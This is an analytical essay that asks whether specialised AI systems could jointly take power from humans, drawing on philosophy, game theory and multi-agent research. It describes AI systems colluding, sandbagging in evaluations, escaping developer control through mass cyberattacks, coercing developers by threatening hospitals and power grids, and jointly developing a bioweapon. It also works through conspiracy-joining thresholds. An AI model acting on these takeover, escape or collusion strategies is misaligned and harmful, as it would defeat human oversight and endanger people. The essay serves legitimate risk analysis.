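# Could Several Specialised AI Systems Cooperate to Take Power from Humans?

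## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize power and leave humanity unable to decide its own future. Most accounts feature one system that outdoes people at practically everything and so needs no help. In a less studied version, several systems that could not take over alone might do so together. One might excel at breaking into computers, another at persuading people and another at military planning.

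*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two possibilities in a footnote. Power might go to individual systems that each surpass humans across many domains, or to "different systems, each more capable than humans in different domains", which cooperate to seize it. The second possibility raises questions that the first does not, and discussing it requires some terms.

### Takeover, power and misalignment

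In a takeover, AI systems themselves seize power. Bales mentions two other ways AI could cause people to lose control. A group of humans might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or the spread of AI might make the world so complicated that humans can no longer steer it.

What people lose can also vary. Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives day to day, and disenfranchisement, where humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is the loss that turns a seizure of power into a takeover, even if people remain alive and prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and of any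 realistic way to regain it.

"Power" here means roughly whatever is useful for a wide range of goals, a broad definition that Bales takes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Money is the obvious example, but technologies for computing or generating energy also count. If power helps with almost any goal, then a system with almost any goal has some reason to acquire it. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

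A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its designers did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Designers may state an objective badly, and the system may follow it as stated even if it recognises what they meant. Training may also produce an unintended goal, because it rewards behaviour and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Designers may then discover the system's goal only when it acts outside its training environment. Neither route requires malice or consciousness. How hard a misaligned system would push for power is disputed. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power, but guesses that they will not seek it insatiably.

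### How capable, and at what

A system is superhuman in a domain if it outperforms the best humans in it. Many superhuman abilities are harmless. For example, chess programs have beaten the best players for decades without gaining power over anyone. The abilities that matter are those covered by Carlsmith's notion of "advanced capability", which Hadshar sets out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. The examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, political and military strategy. These are power-relevant domains, and so is hacking.

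Advanced capability is the lowest level on a scale. The next is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Here, a general AI means one system that matches or outperforms humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. The top level is superintelligence, which would be far more capable than that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. Each level roughly includes the ones below it. A domain-specialised system outperforms the best humans in one or a few domains but not in most others, so it can reach only the lowest level. The coalition picture is about systems of this kind.

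The idea that limited AI systems could be dangerous is not new. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that AI need not be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten humanity's existence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that more limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions. Some philosophers go further and hold that superiority in enough domains relevant to power would suffice for a takeover. None of these claims is an argument that several limited systems would act together.

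An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can run at once. Bales says it is unclear how to count AI systems, since what looks like many systems might be many threads of one, but he sets the question aside as unimportant for his purposes. It matters for a coalition of specialists, because a thousand instances of a model that is superhuman only at hacking can do a great deal of hacking but still cannot plan a war.

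### The argument in five premises

A coalition is a set of parties who act together for a joint gain, whatever their separate goals. The argument that a coalition of specialised AI systems could take over needs five premises:

1. Each member is superhuman in at least one power-relevant domain.
2. The members' pooled abilities suffice for a takeover, although no single member's do.
3. The members can reason about cooperating. Each can work out what the others want, what they can contribute and what acting together would bring.
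4. The members can make an agreement hold, so that none of them expects to do better by breaking it.
5. Allying with one another pays each member better than anything humans offer.

If all five hold, and the members are misaligned and want power, they have both the means and a motive to take it together.

The premises about reasoning, agreement and payoff follow three questions that Bales lists in the footnote on cooperation: whether AI systems can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether people have anything that an alliance of AI systems would want, and whether such systems have better ways of securing cooperation among themselves than with people. The third question bears on both agreement and payoff, because a promise is worth less the more likely the partner is to break it. If AI systems can bind themselves to each other but people cannot bind themselves to AI systems, an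 AI system may prefer a modest offer from another AI to a generous one from humans.

A single general AI would need much less to take power. Its abilities must still suffice for a takeover, but one system already has them all. It has no partners to find or persuade, and none who could defect or report the plan to the authorities. The argument for this case therefore doesn't need the premises about reasoning with others and ensuring that agreements hold, or the comparison between AI and human allies.

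A general AI that runs as many instances still has to coordinate them, though copies with the same training may well share the same aims. Even a lone system would have reason to seize power only if it expected to do better that way than by dealing with people. Bales points out that war harms even the victor and that humans would probably retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, so a system might gain more from peaceful trade than from force.

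Each extra premise gives the argument another way to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that evidence for one step of a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has an independent 1/2 chance of being misaligned and willing to join a takeover. The chance that one particular general AI meets this condition is then 1/2, while the chance that three particular specialists all meet it is 1/8.

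That reassuring result depends on there being only one candidate for each role. With four candidates in each of the three domains, the chance that every domain has at least one willing system is (1 − 1/16)³, or about 82%. The chance that at least one of four general AIs is willing is about 94%, so the gap is much smaller. These figures also assume that each system's willingness is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Systems from the same company, or trained by similar methods, could easily go wrong in the same way, which would narrow the gap further.

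When there are many AI systems, the potential members of a coalition could also be allies for humans. Bales notes that in a world where several systems compete and none dominates, humans might ally with some of them against others.

### Cooperation as an assumption

Writers on AI risk often assume cooperation between AI systems. Bales is unusually open about this assumption. In the argument he reports, AI systems come to surpass humans in many domains, outnumber them, and operate within military and economic systems. They might then be able to seize further power, "at least if they could coordinate". The coalition argument mostly has to establish that they could coordinate.

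Elsewhere Bales imagines a coalition whose members sign a binding contract to seize control and use it to promote every member's goals. Even a system with modest goals might sign if control were easy enough to get. He adds that the scenario relies on strong assumptions about coordination. He twice sets aside questions about interactions among many systems, saying they need a paper of their own.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways humanity might survive AI into two groups. In some, AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. In the others, AI becomes extremely powerful but does not destroy humanity, because its goals prevent that or because people can detect and disable dangerous systems. They also consider a danger that does not require superintelligence, which they call "supernumerosity",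 in which millions of human-level AIs control weapons systems and large parts of the economy and compete strategically with humans.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the AIs as one side, but they do not explain how millions of systems would come to act as one, and they do not discuss domain-specific systems joining forces. They briefly consider a failure to cooperate in a "multipolar" story, where humanity survives because several misaligned agents are locked in stable conflict with one another. They treat this stalemate as a limiting case of oversight and doubt that it would stay safe over the long run.

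Leonard Dung takes up this gap in his commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He defines multipolar scenarios as those in which many AI systems with superhuman capacities come to exist, and objects that some of them do not fit the four stories well. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept multipolar outcomes as a fifth story and offer a simple model in which *p* is the chance that a superintelligent AI turns out aligned. With a single such AI, humanity survives with probability *p* and otherwise loses everything. With many, a fraction *p* of them are aligned. If they all bargain, the aligned systems end up with roughly a share *p* of all resources, and humanity survives on that share. Anyone averse to risk should prefer a sure share *p* of the resources to a chance *p* of getting all of them, so many AIs look safer than one.

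The result depends on the systems bargaining with each other, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge. If they fight instead, the chance of survival may be much lower. Misaligned systems might also find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, and aligned systems might be less capable and so have less bargaining power. The model also has a gap that matters for the coalition argument, since it includes aligned and misaligned systems in one bargain but doesn't rule out a separate deal among the misaligned ones that excludes everyone else.

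Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, mostly picture loss of control as the escape of one superintelligence. They also describe a standoff in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects humans to shut it down, so both have an incentive to strike first. This two-party description fits a single AI system, but treating several systems as one party called "AI" accepts the premises about reasoning, agreement and payoff without arguing for them.

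### Specialised by training and specialised by role

When Bales wrote in 2024, the coalition picture was appealing because it did not require general AI, which sceptics he cites doubted was possible or near. That appeal is weaker in December 2026 because the strongest AI systems are general models that can each write software, hold a conversation and plan a project. Rendall and colleagues report that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few maintain it has already arrived.

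So "specialised" has two meanings, and the strength of the five premises depends on which is meant. Some systems are specialised by training. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes into which proteins fold, is a standard example, and Bales counts protein-structure prediction among the domains where AI already far exceeds human ability. Other systems are specialised by role. A company gives one instance of a general model the instructions, tools and permissions for a single job, such as guarding a network, and gives another instance a different job. Each instance keeps the model's general abilities but has narrower access and information.

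AlphaFold is superhuman at a task that matters to science, but it is not an agent. It takes a protein's sequence and predicts its structure. A coalition could use it as a tool, but it could not be a member because it cannot consider an offer or keep a promise.

A general model in a narrow role can understand and make proposals, which supports the premise about reasoning but makes the premise about pooling harder to defend. Two instances of the same model have the same abilities whatever their jobs, so they can pool only access, such as passwords, budgets, private information and control of machines. A group of such instances might be dangerous, but more in the way a conspiracy among well-placed employees is than in the way a team of rare experts is. The agents that cooperated without being asked to in several incidents in 2026 were general models of this kind. Such cooperation is collusion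 if the people responsible for the systems did not intend it and would not accept it.

A model between these two fits all five premises best. It is general enough to negotiate but superhuman in only one or two domains relevant to power. Further training in a single field could produce such a model, and so could the uneven progress of AI capabilities that Rendall and colleagues note. Its place in a coalition might not last, however, because its next version may no longer need the partners.

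## Whether specialists' abilities add up to those of one general system

How much a specialised system gains from partners depends on how their abilities combine. Abilities do not simply add up, although the premise that pooled abilities could suffice for a takeover makes it sound as if they do. For example, a great hacker and a great negotiator working together do not have the skills of a competent military commander.

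### How abilities combine

Psychologists who study groups distinguish three kinds of task. In an additive task, such as clearing snow, everyone's output goes into one total, so each extra person helps. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a riddle, the group does as well as its best member, because only one person needs to find the answer. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing on one rope, the group does only as well as its weakest member, because everyone has to move at the pace of the slowest climber.

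Some resources for a takeover, such as money and computing power, add up across systems. Breaking into networks is disjunctive, meaning that only one of many attempts has to succeed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists strategies that would need many AI systems to take part. In a "blitzkrieg", many systems launch cyberattacks at once to copy themselves out of their developers' control, which raises the chance that at least one escapes. In a "strike", systems that run hospitals, power grids or food supplies threaten to shut down these services unless the developers help the systems escape. Each additional site they control adds to the threat.

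The plan as a whole is conjunctive, though, because the systems would have to do all of several things: stay hidden while they prepared, secure computers that people could not switch off, and survive the human response. Skill at hacking would not make up for a lack of electricity. Secrecy depends on every member, since one careless system can expose all the others. If several routes to power exist, a coalition can choose one that avoids its weaknesses, though it may still have to complete every step of that route. A gap in its abilities would matter little if there were many routes but could be fatal to the plan if there were only one, and nobody knows how many there are.

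### A worked example

Suppose a plan needs success in six domains, and success in each is independent of the others. The numbers here are invented. A generalist that succeeds in each domain with probability 0.7 completes the plan with probability 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. Six specialists, each succeeding in its own domain with probability 0.95, complete it with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74.

The specialists also have to pass work to one another. If the plan has five hand-offs, and each succeeds with probability 0.9, the team's chance of success falls to 0.74 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.43. If the team then loses one specialist, and the others have only a 0.2 chance of success in its domain, the total drops to about 0.09, which is lower than the generalist's.

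In this example, leaving a domain uncovered hurts the team more than unreliable cooperation does. With all six domains covered, each hand-off could fail almost a third of the time before the team did as badly as the generalist. With one domain uncovered, the team needs at least a 0.26 chance of success there to match the generalist. The generalist would match the full team's 0.43 if it had a 0.87 chance of success in every domain, which is still lower than the specialists' chances. A coalition's advantage is therefore largest while general systems are mediocre in every domain, and it disappears well before they become as good as specialists.

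The assumption of independence puts the generalist at a disadvantage. Its successes may depend on a common factor, such as whether it has understood the situation correctly. It would then tend to succeed or fail in all six domains together, and its overall chance could be as high as 0.7. The example also allows only one try at each step. If each domain allows two undetected tries and each hand-off still allows one, the generalist's chance, still assuming independence, rises to 0.57 and the full team's to 0.58. Retries make up for mediocre skill, and coordination then limits the team.

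### Arguments that specialists would be enough

Some philosophers think that superiority in "sufficiently many" power-relevant domains would be enough to take power from humans. They point out that humans came to control the planet because of their cognitive superiority over other mammals. Besides any advantage in skill, AI works faster than a brain, doesn't tire and can be copied. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer able to train a powerful system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. People may also give such systems control of infrastructure because the systems are useful.

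The comparison with other mammals suits a general AI better than it suits a team of specialists, because humans became better than chimpanzees at planning, communicating, making tools and learning from one another, all in the same brain. The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently many" domains, and nobody has attached a number to it. The philosophers claim that many kinds of limited system could each take power alone, whereas a coalition has to assemble "sufficiently many" domains from different members, which must then hand work to one another.

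Another argument relies on the number of AI copies and doesn't assume superhuman ability. Suppose a developer trains a system about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. According to estimates from the early 2020s, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research cheaper ways to run themselves, so their numbers would grow. If they were hostile and united, humanity would be in serious trouble even if the copies could act only through the internet.

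This argument adds up the workers' abilities, which works because every worker in the example is a generalist. Copies of a narrow specialist can make the coalition stronger in a domain it already covers, but they can't add a domain it lacks.

Clymer and colleagues describe a strategy closer to a coalition, which they call "hivemind". They note that humanity's greatest achievements, such as the Apollo missions, came from large-scale cooperation, and suggest that many AI systems might similarly develop a biological weapon by sharing insights, even if no single system could. They propose testing this by measuring how the quality of such research changes as the number of systems goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The systems might deliberately underperform in such a test, but Clymer and colleagues think that checking a random sample of outputs would expose the worst cases.

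Apollo engineers were specialists by training, but each had the general competence of a human. An engineer could read a colleague's memo, notice that it contradicted her own assumptions and ask about it. Apollo and other human institutions are therefore good evidence that generally competent beings with different expertise can achieve things together that none could achieve alone, but they provide little evidence about narrow systems, which lack that general competence.

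### Patchwork AGI

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) is an early account of how broad ability could come from narrow parts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to arise from coordinating many modular services, each limited to a task, than from one monolithic agent. Such a collection could be enormously capable even if none of its services were the kind of system that would join a conspiracy.

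Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the services with agents. In their "patchwork AGI", agents that each fall short of AGI reach general intelligence as a network, because their skills and tools complement one another. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A breaks up the job, Agent B searches for news and company filings, Agent C extracts the figures from them, and Agent D runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

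Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour networks of specialised agents. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper agents tuned to particular needs. Software that guides a model through one kind of work also tends to make it worse at other kinds, which adds to the specialisation. Shared communication standards let agents find and hire one another. General ability might then accumulate slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. It might even arise without an orchestrator, if agents buy the skills they lack from other agents. Because there may be no clear moment when a network becomes generally capable, they suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone.

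People can also be part of the patchwork. Agents might set the goals and coordinate while paying humans for narrow expert tasks or physical work. A coalition could fill gaps in its abilities this way. In the worked example, hiring people who don't know what they are contributing to could raise the uncovered domain well above 0.2, but it would also give more people a chance to notice.

One argument for the patchwork hypothesis has weakened since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues argued that individual models had patchy skills, and noted that most could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models gain the skills they lacked, fewer tasks need a network. Models still differ in price, tools and access, but these are mostly differences of role.

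A group of specialised systems could also have broad capability without sharing an aim. A market can build an aircraft, for example, without anyone in it intending to invade a country. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a group of agents may itself behave as an agent, as a corporation can, with motives different from its members'. To take power, a patchwork of systems would need something like this, or members that want power for themselves.

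### Who would do the planning

Agent A coordinates the financial report. It decides what the report needs, which agent should supply each part and whether the parts fit together. A takeover would need coordination on a vastly larger scale, while conditions change and other parties try to stop it. No member of a coalition made up entirely of narrow specialists can do this. A narrow system might not even be able to reason about its partners.

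The coalition could recruit a specialist in strategy, but strategy seems to be a general ability. To choose between hacking a power company and bribing its manager, a planner has to know roughly what hacking can achieve, how managers respond to bribes and what the police will do next. It must also recognise when a partner's report is wrong. A system that could do all this would be close to a general AI, and the other members would be more like its tools than its allies. This would be the familiar scenario in which a single general system seizes power with some specialised help.

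This objection is strong but not decisive. Generals command pilots and surgeons whose work they could not do themselves. A planner needs to understand each domain well enough to use its experts, which takes less ability than being superhuman in it. A general model that was merely competent at most things could do the planning, while specialists handled the tasks that required superhuman ability. Such a coalition fits the argument's premises, provided that competent planning is enough.

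Some sceptics about AI takeover accept that teams of specialists will be the most capable systems and find this reassuring. The best triathlete would lose to a relay team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. Similarly, the most capable AI designs may be groups of specialised systems under a manager that need not be very clever. The specialised systems might be too narrow to scheme. If the manager rebelled, people could replace it with an obedient one and lose little.

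The same sceptics doubt that any early system could plan a conquest. All complex software has bugs and all minds have flaws. Training removes the flaws that affect a system's main job, but not the others. A takeover would also include steps that no one can figure out in advance, such as getting a new weapon to work. These steps require experiments, which take time and may attract attention. Failed attempts by weaker systems would also put people on guard.

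The usual reply is that developers are already training AI for much of what a takeover would require, including planning strategically, finding security flaws, doing research, dealing with people and running large organisations. Taking control of people has more in common with running a multinational company than with playing chess. Sceptics answer that no human is the best at all these skills, and that the best AI at each will likewise be a specialist. But general models have tended to improve at nearly everything from one generation to the next, whereas a person who trains as a lawyer does not become a better surgeon.

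Both sides can be right because they assume different opponents. A generalist has to surpass only human experts to overpower people who have no AI of their own. If the best specialised AI systems defend those people, the generalist has to beat those systems too, and a specialist's edge then matters a great deal. A coalition would be most useful to a power-seeking system in this second case, and it would need some of the defending systems to change sides.

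### Teams against single agents

Researchers have compared teams of AI agents with single agents, but almost always using general models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The study tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program merged their output. In others, an orchestrator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both methods. Teams and single agents had the same total budget for reasoning.

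| Benchmark | Type of task | Success of one agent | Teams relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

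The average difference between teams and single agents was −0.3%, but results varied enormously between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft can't be divided this way because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither task needed its own agent, and used its budget on messages.

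A takeover would probably involve both kinds of work. Surveying thousands of targets resembles the financial task, but carrying out a plan in which each move depends on the previous one resembles the Minecraft task, where every team structure did worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust statistical result, and it suggests that general models will benefit less from working in teams as they improve. Coordination also quickly increased the amount of reasoning required. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, and the curve they fitted predicts about 157 for a team of ten.

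On the web research task, they also mixed strong and weak models. Teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the team with a weak orchestrator and strong workers also beat an all-strong team, by 0.42 to 0.32. This fits the idea that the planner need not be the most capable member of a team, although directing a web search requires little strategy.

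Comparisons between a team and a single agent are easy to get wrong, because the team usually uses more computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies for this problem. Many had compared a team with a single run of one model. A fairer comparison is with one model that answers several times and takes the most common answer. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that were sampled repeatedly or given a matched computing budget. In debate experiments by Choi and colleagues, for instance, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents 71.5%. A vote among five answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%.

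Tran and Kiela got a similar result in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). They tested single agents and five types of team on questions that require linking several facts, with the same limit on how much reasoning text each could write. The single agents matched or beat the teams, except when the researchers impaired the single agents' ability to use the information they were given.

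Newer models have not obviously changed this. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on designing electricity supply for eight regions. The team's designs cost the same as the single agent's in five regions and slightly more in the other three. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that when agents build web applications, each agent uses the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination uses more text than it saves.

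These results suggest that adding agents does not automatically make a team more capable. They are weaker evidence about teams of specialists, because the agents in most of these teams had much the same skills. Kim and colleagues say that teams of domain-specialised models still need testing.

### When differences between members help

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a mathematical reason to expect specialists to gain more from pooling what they know than copies do. Conversation among agents can add information about the answer only if they hold different evidence. Agents with the same evidence may reason better by talking, but they could also have spent that effort reasoning alone. In an extreme example of different evidence, three agents each know the result of a different coin toss and must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. Any two results give no clue to the answer, so the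 agents need to combine all three.

Specialists in a coalition might hold complementary evidence, but to benefit from it they must also share it and understand what they receive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with an open-weight model on a task that splits the relevant facts among the agents. The debating agents scored lower than they would have by guessing randomly among the four options.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured how much a team gains from having different agents. They count the team's "effective channels", meaning lines of reasoning that don't repeat one another. If each new channel has a chance α of finding evidence that the others missed, at most (1 − α)ᴷ of the original uncertainty remains after K channels. With α at 0.3, at most 49% remains after two channels and 17% after five. Agents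 that all reason alike count as roughly one channel, however many there are. In the experiments, two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect may not be as large in the strongest systems.

This weakens the argument from numbers a little. A hundred million copies can do a hundred million jobs, but they may not have many more ideas than a dozen would. Mixing stronger and weaker models does not add useful diversity either. When Kim and colleagues tested such mixed teams under an orchestrator, the teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the strong model.

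Even when a team includes an expert, the other members may not follow its judgment. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had groups of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the groups ranked fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and the researchers gave one member the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The groups made about 79% more error than that member did alone. Telling them who the expert was did not help: the figure was then 82%. Human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

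A simple model in *PACE* suggests why discussion can make accurate agents less accurate. In the model, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Another round lowers the group's average accuracy whenever that accuracy is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is 75%, so a group of agents that are right 90% of the time would become less accurate after another round.

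The title of Pappu and colleagues' paper overstates the case, though. They also tested stronger models on five academic benchmarks, where different models were good at different questions. Without help, the teams scored below their best single member on all five. When the researchers told the teams which model had the most expertise on each question, the teams beat their best member on four. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they scored 36%, compared with 29% for their best member. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the pattern suggests that a team can outperform its best member if it can identify its most expert member on each question.

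A coalition of specialists would already know which member was the expert in hacking or persuasion, and would leave that work to the expert instead of settling technical questions by discussion and a vote. The habit of compromise would harm their planning, where the members' views overlap and nobody is clearly the authority.

Compromise also limited the harm one member could do. When Pappu and colleagues instructed a member to sabotage the ranking, the group's result barely suffered, because the others diluted its bad advice. People who hoped to wreck a coalition by planting a system loyal to them could not count on bad advice alone. A planted system that reported the plan to its owners would be much harder to counteract.

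### Ten thousand general agents

The most impressive case of pooling so far involved general AI systems rather than specialists. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of its agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to the company's account in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). A computer has checked the proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The agents worked in parallel, and none supplied a field of knowledge that the others lacked. They repeatedly constructed candidate solutions, corrected them and verified the results, according to *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, an article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone).

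By OpenAI's account, the overheads that Kim and colleagues measured in small teams did not stop a very large team from producing an extraordinary result. Mathematics suits such a team unusually well because failed attempts use only computing time, one correct argument is enough, and a computer can check it. Agents planning to seize power would have no such checker. They could not find out whether people would resist, or whether a weapon would work, without taking actions that people might notice.

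## The reasoning an AI system needs in order to cooperate

OpenAI gave the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem a common task, so they did not have to decide whether to cooperate. Nobody would have told the members of a takeover coalition to work together, so each would have to discover that it had potential partners, work out what they wanted and judge whether they would join.

### Six abilities

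To decide for itself whether to join a coalition, a system must be able to:

1. notice that other agents exist and make choices of their own
2. model what they want and what they believe
3. see a joint gain, meaning an outcome that every party prefers to what it would get alone
4. settle on one plan when several would work
5. predict which partners will defect, by dropping out or betraying the plan
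6. act on that prediction, by joining, staying out or choosing other partners

AlphaFold has none of these abilities, because it can predict how proteins fold without distinguishing agents from other sources of data. A system trained only to find flaws in software might have to anticipate what a defender will do, but it could treat the defender as another part of the network. Persuading people or outmanoeuvring an army requires some idea of what the other side believes and wants, so training in persuasion or military strategy teaches a system to model others, though even that system may never have made a joint plan with an equal.

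Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, treats the lack of these abilities as a safety feature. He thinks people who want AI to design nanotechnology (machines built with molecular precision) would be much safer with one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology than with several AIs that spy on one another and expose one another's deceptions. Those several AIs would have to think about other minds and how to deceive them, which is much of what a conspiracy requires. The single AI would have an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all, though Yudkowsky still expects this design to fail.

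The recommendation works only if a system can do its job without thinking about minds. That is plausible for chemistry. If a nanotechnology system never thought about minds, a coalition could use it as a tool, but it could not be a member, and the same is true of AlphaFold. Persuasion and strategy plausibly can't be done without thinking about minds, so some of the specialists a coalition would need can't be made safe this way.

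### How sure each member has to be

Even a system with all six abilities takes a risk by joining. Suppose a plan needs all *n* members, and each joins with probability *p*, independently of the others. A member that joins gains *G* if the plan succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, while staying out pays 0. For a member that joins, the plan succeeds only if the other *n* − 1 join too, which has probability *p*ⁿ⁻¹. The expected payoff from joining is therefore *p*ⁿ⁻¹*G* − (1 − *p*ⁿ⁻¹)*L*. A member should join when this is at least 0, which means

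*p*ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The table gives the lowest *p* at which joining makes sense, for two invented sets of stakes.

| Members | *G* = 10, *L* = 5 | *G* = 10, *L* = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

If members would gain twice as much from success as they would lose from failure, two can cooperate without being confident in each other, but ten would each need to be 89% sure of each partner. A system that expects people to shut it down or retrain it after a failed attempt might have far more to lose than to gain, in which case even two members would need to be nearly certain of each other.

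The formula assumes that the plan always works if everyone joins. If it works only half the time, five members with *G* = 10 and *L* = 5 need a *p* of 0.90 instead of 0.76. With *L* = 90, even a *p* of 1 would not be enough.

Other changes make joining easier. If a member's partners are all copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance that they all join is *p* however many there are, so the threshold for *L* = 5 stays at 0.33. Spare members also lower the threshold, from 0.76 to about 0.51 if any four of five members can carry out the plan. But a member that isn't essential might free-ride by staying out and hoping to share in the gains.

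When every member is essential, free-riding is impossible because staying out ruins the plan. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part but can each catch a hare alone. There are two stable outcomes, one where everyone joins and one where nobody does. Which one occurs depends on what each member expects the others to do, and so on how well it can estimate *p*. Reading one another's code would help, but members that can't do this have to infer what their partners think.

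### Modelling a partner

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, children typically develop it between the ages of 3 and 7. The best-known test is a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child with theory of mind knows that Sally will look for it in the basket. Language models often do well on such stories, but their training data may have included many versions of them.

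Answering questions about a partner's beliefs is also different from using those beliefs to choose an action. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, calls the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind, and finds that a system can have either one without the other. A coalition member needs the functional kind. Language models seem to understand a situation better than the partner in it. *ToMAS* (2026) cites earlier work in which models scored above 80% on questions about how a coordination task worked, but below 40% on questions about what their partner knew.

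*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) tested functional theory of mind with 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household. Each agent has access to only some of the rooms, knows some private facts and can send only a few messages. One agent might have to put a bowl on a table and make sure that another agent, who can't see the table, knows it is there. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had the same information, so a failure should reflect poor reasoning about partners rather than difficulty with the physical task.

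On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45% of the questions about their partners' beliefs correctly. GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models succeeded in 3% to 7% of individual attempts. Typical failures included withholding information a partner needed and ignoring what a partner could not do.

The score of zero on the harder half of the tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers generated those tasks mainly from examples that models had already failed. On the other half, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of single attempts but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about its partners' beliefs. On those tasks it acted on its partners' knowledge better than it described it, so the problem is not simply that these models know what their partners think and fail to use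 it.

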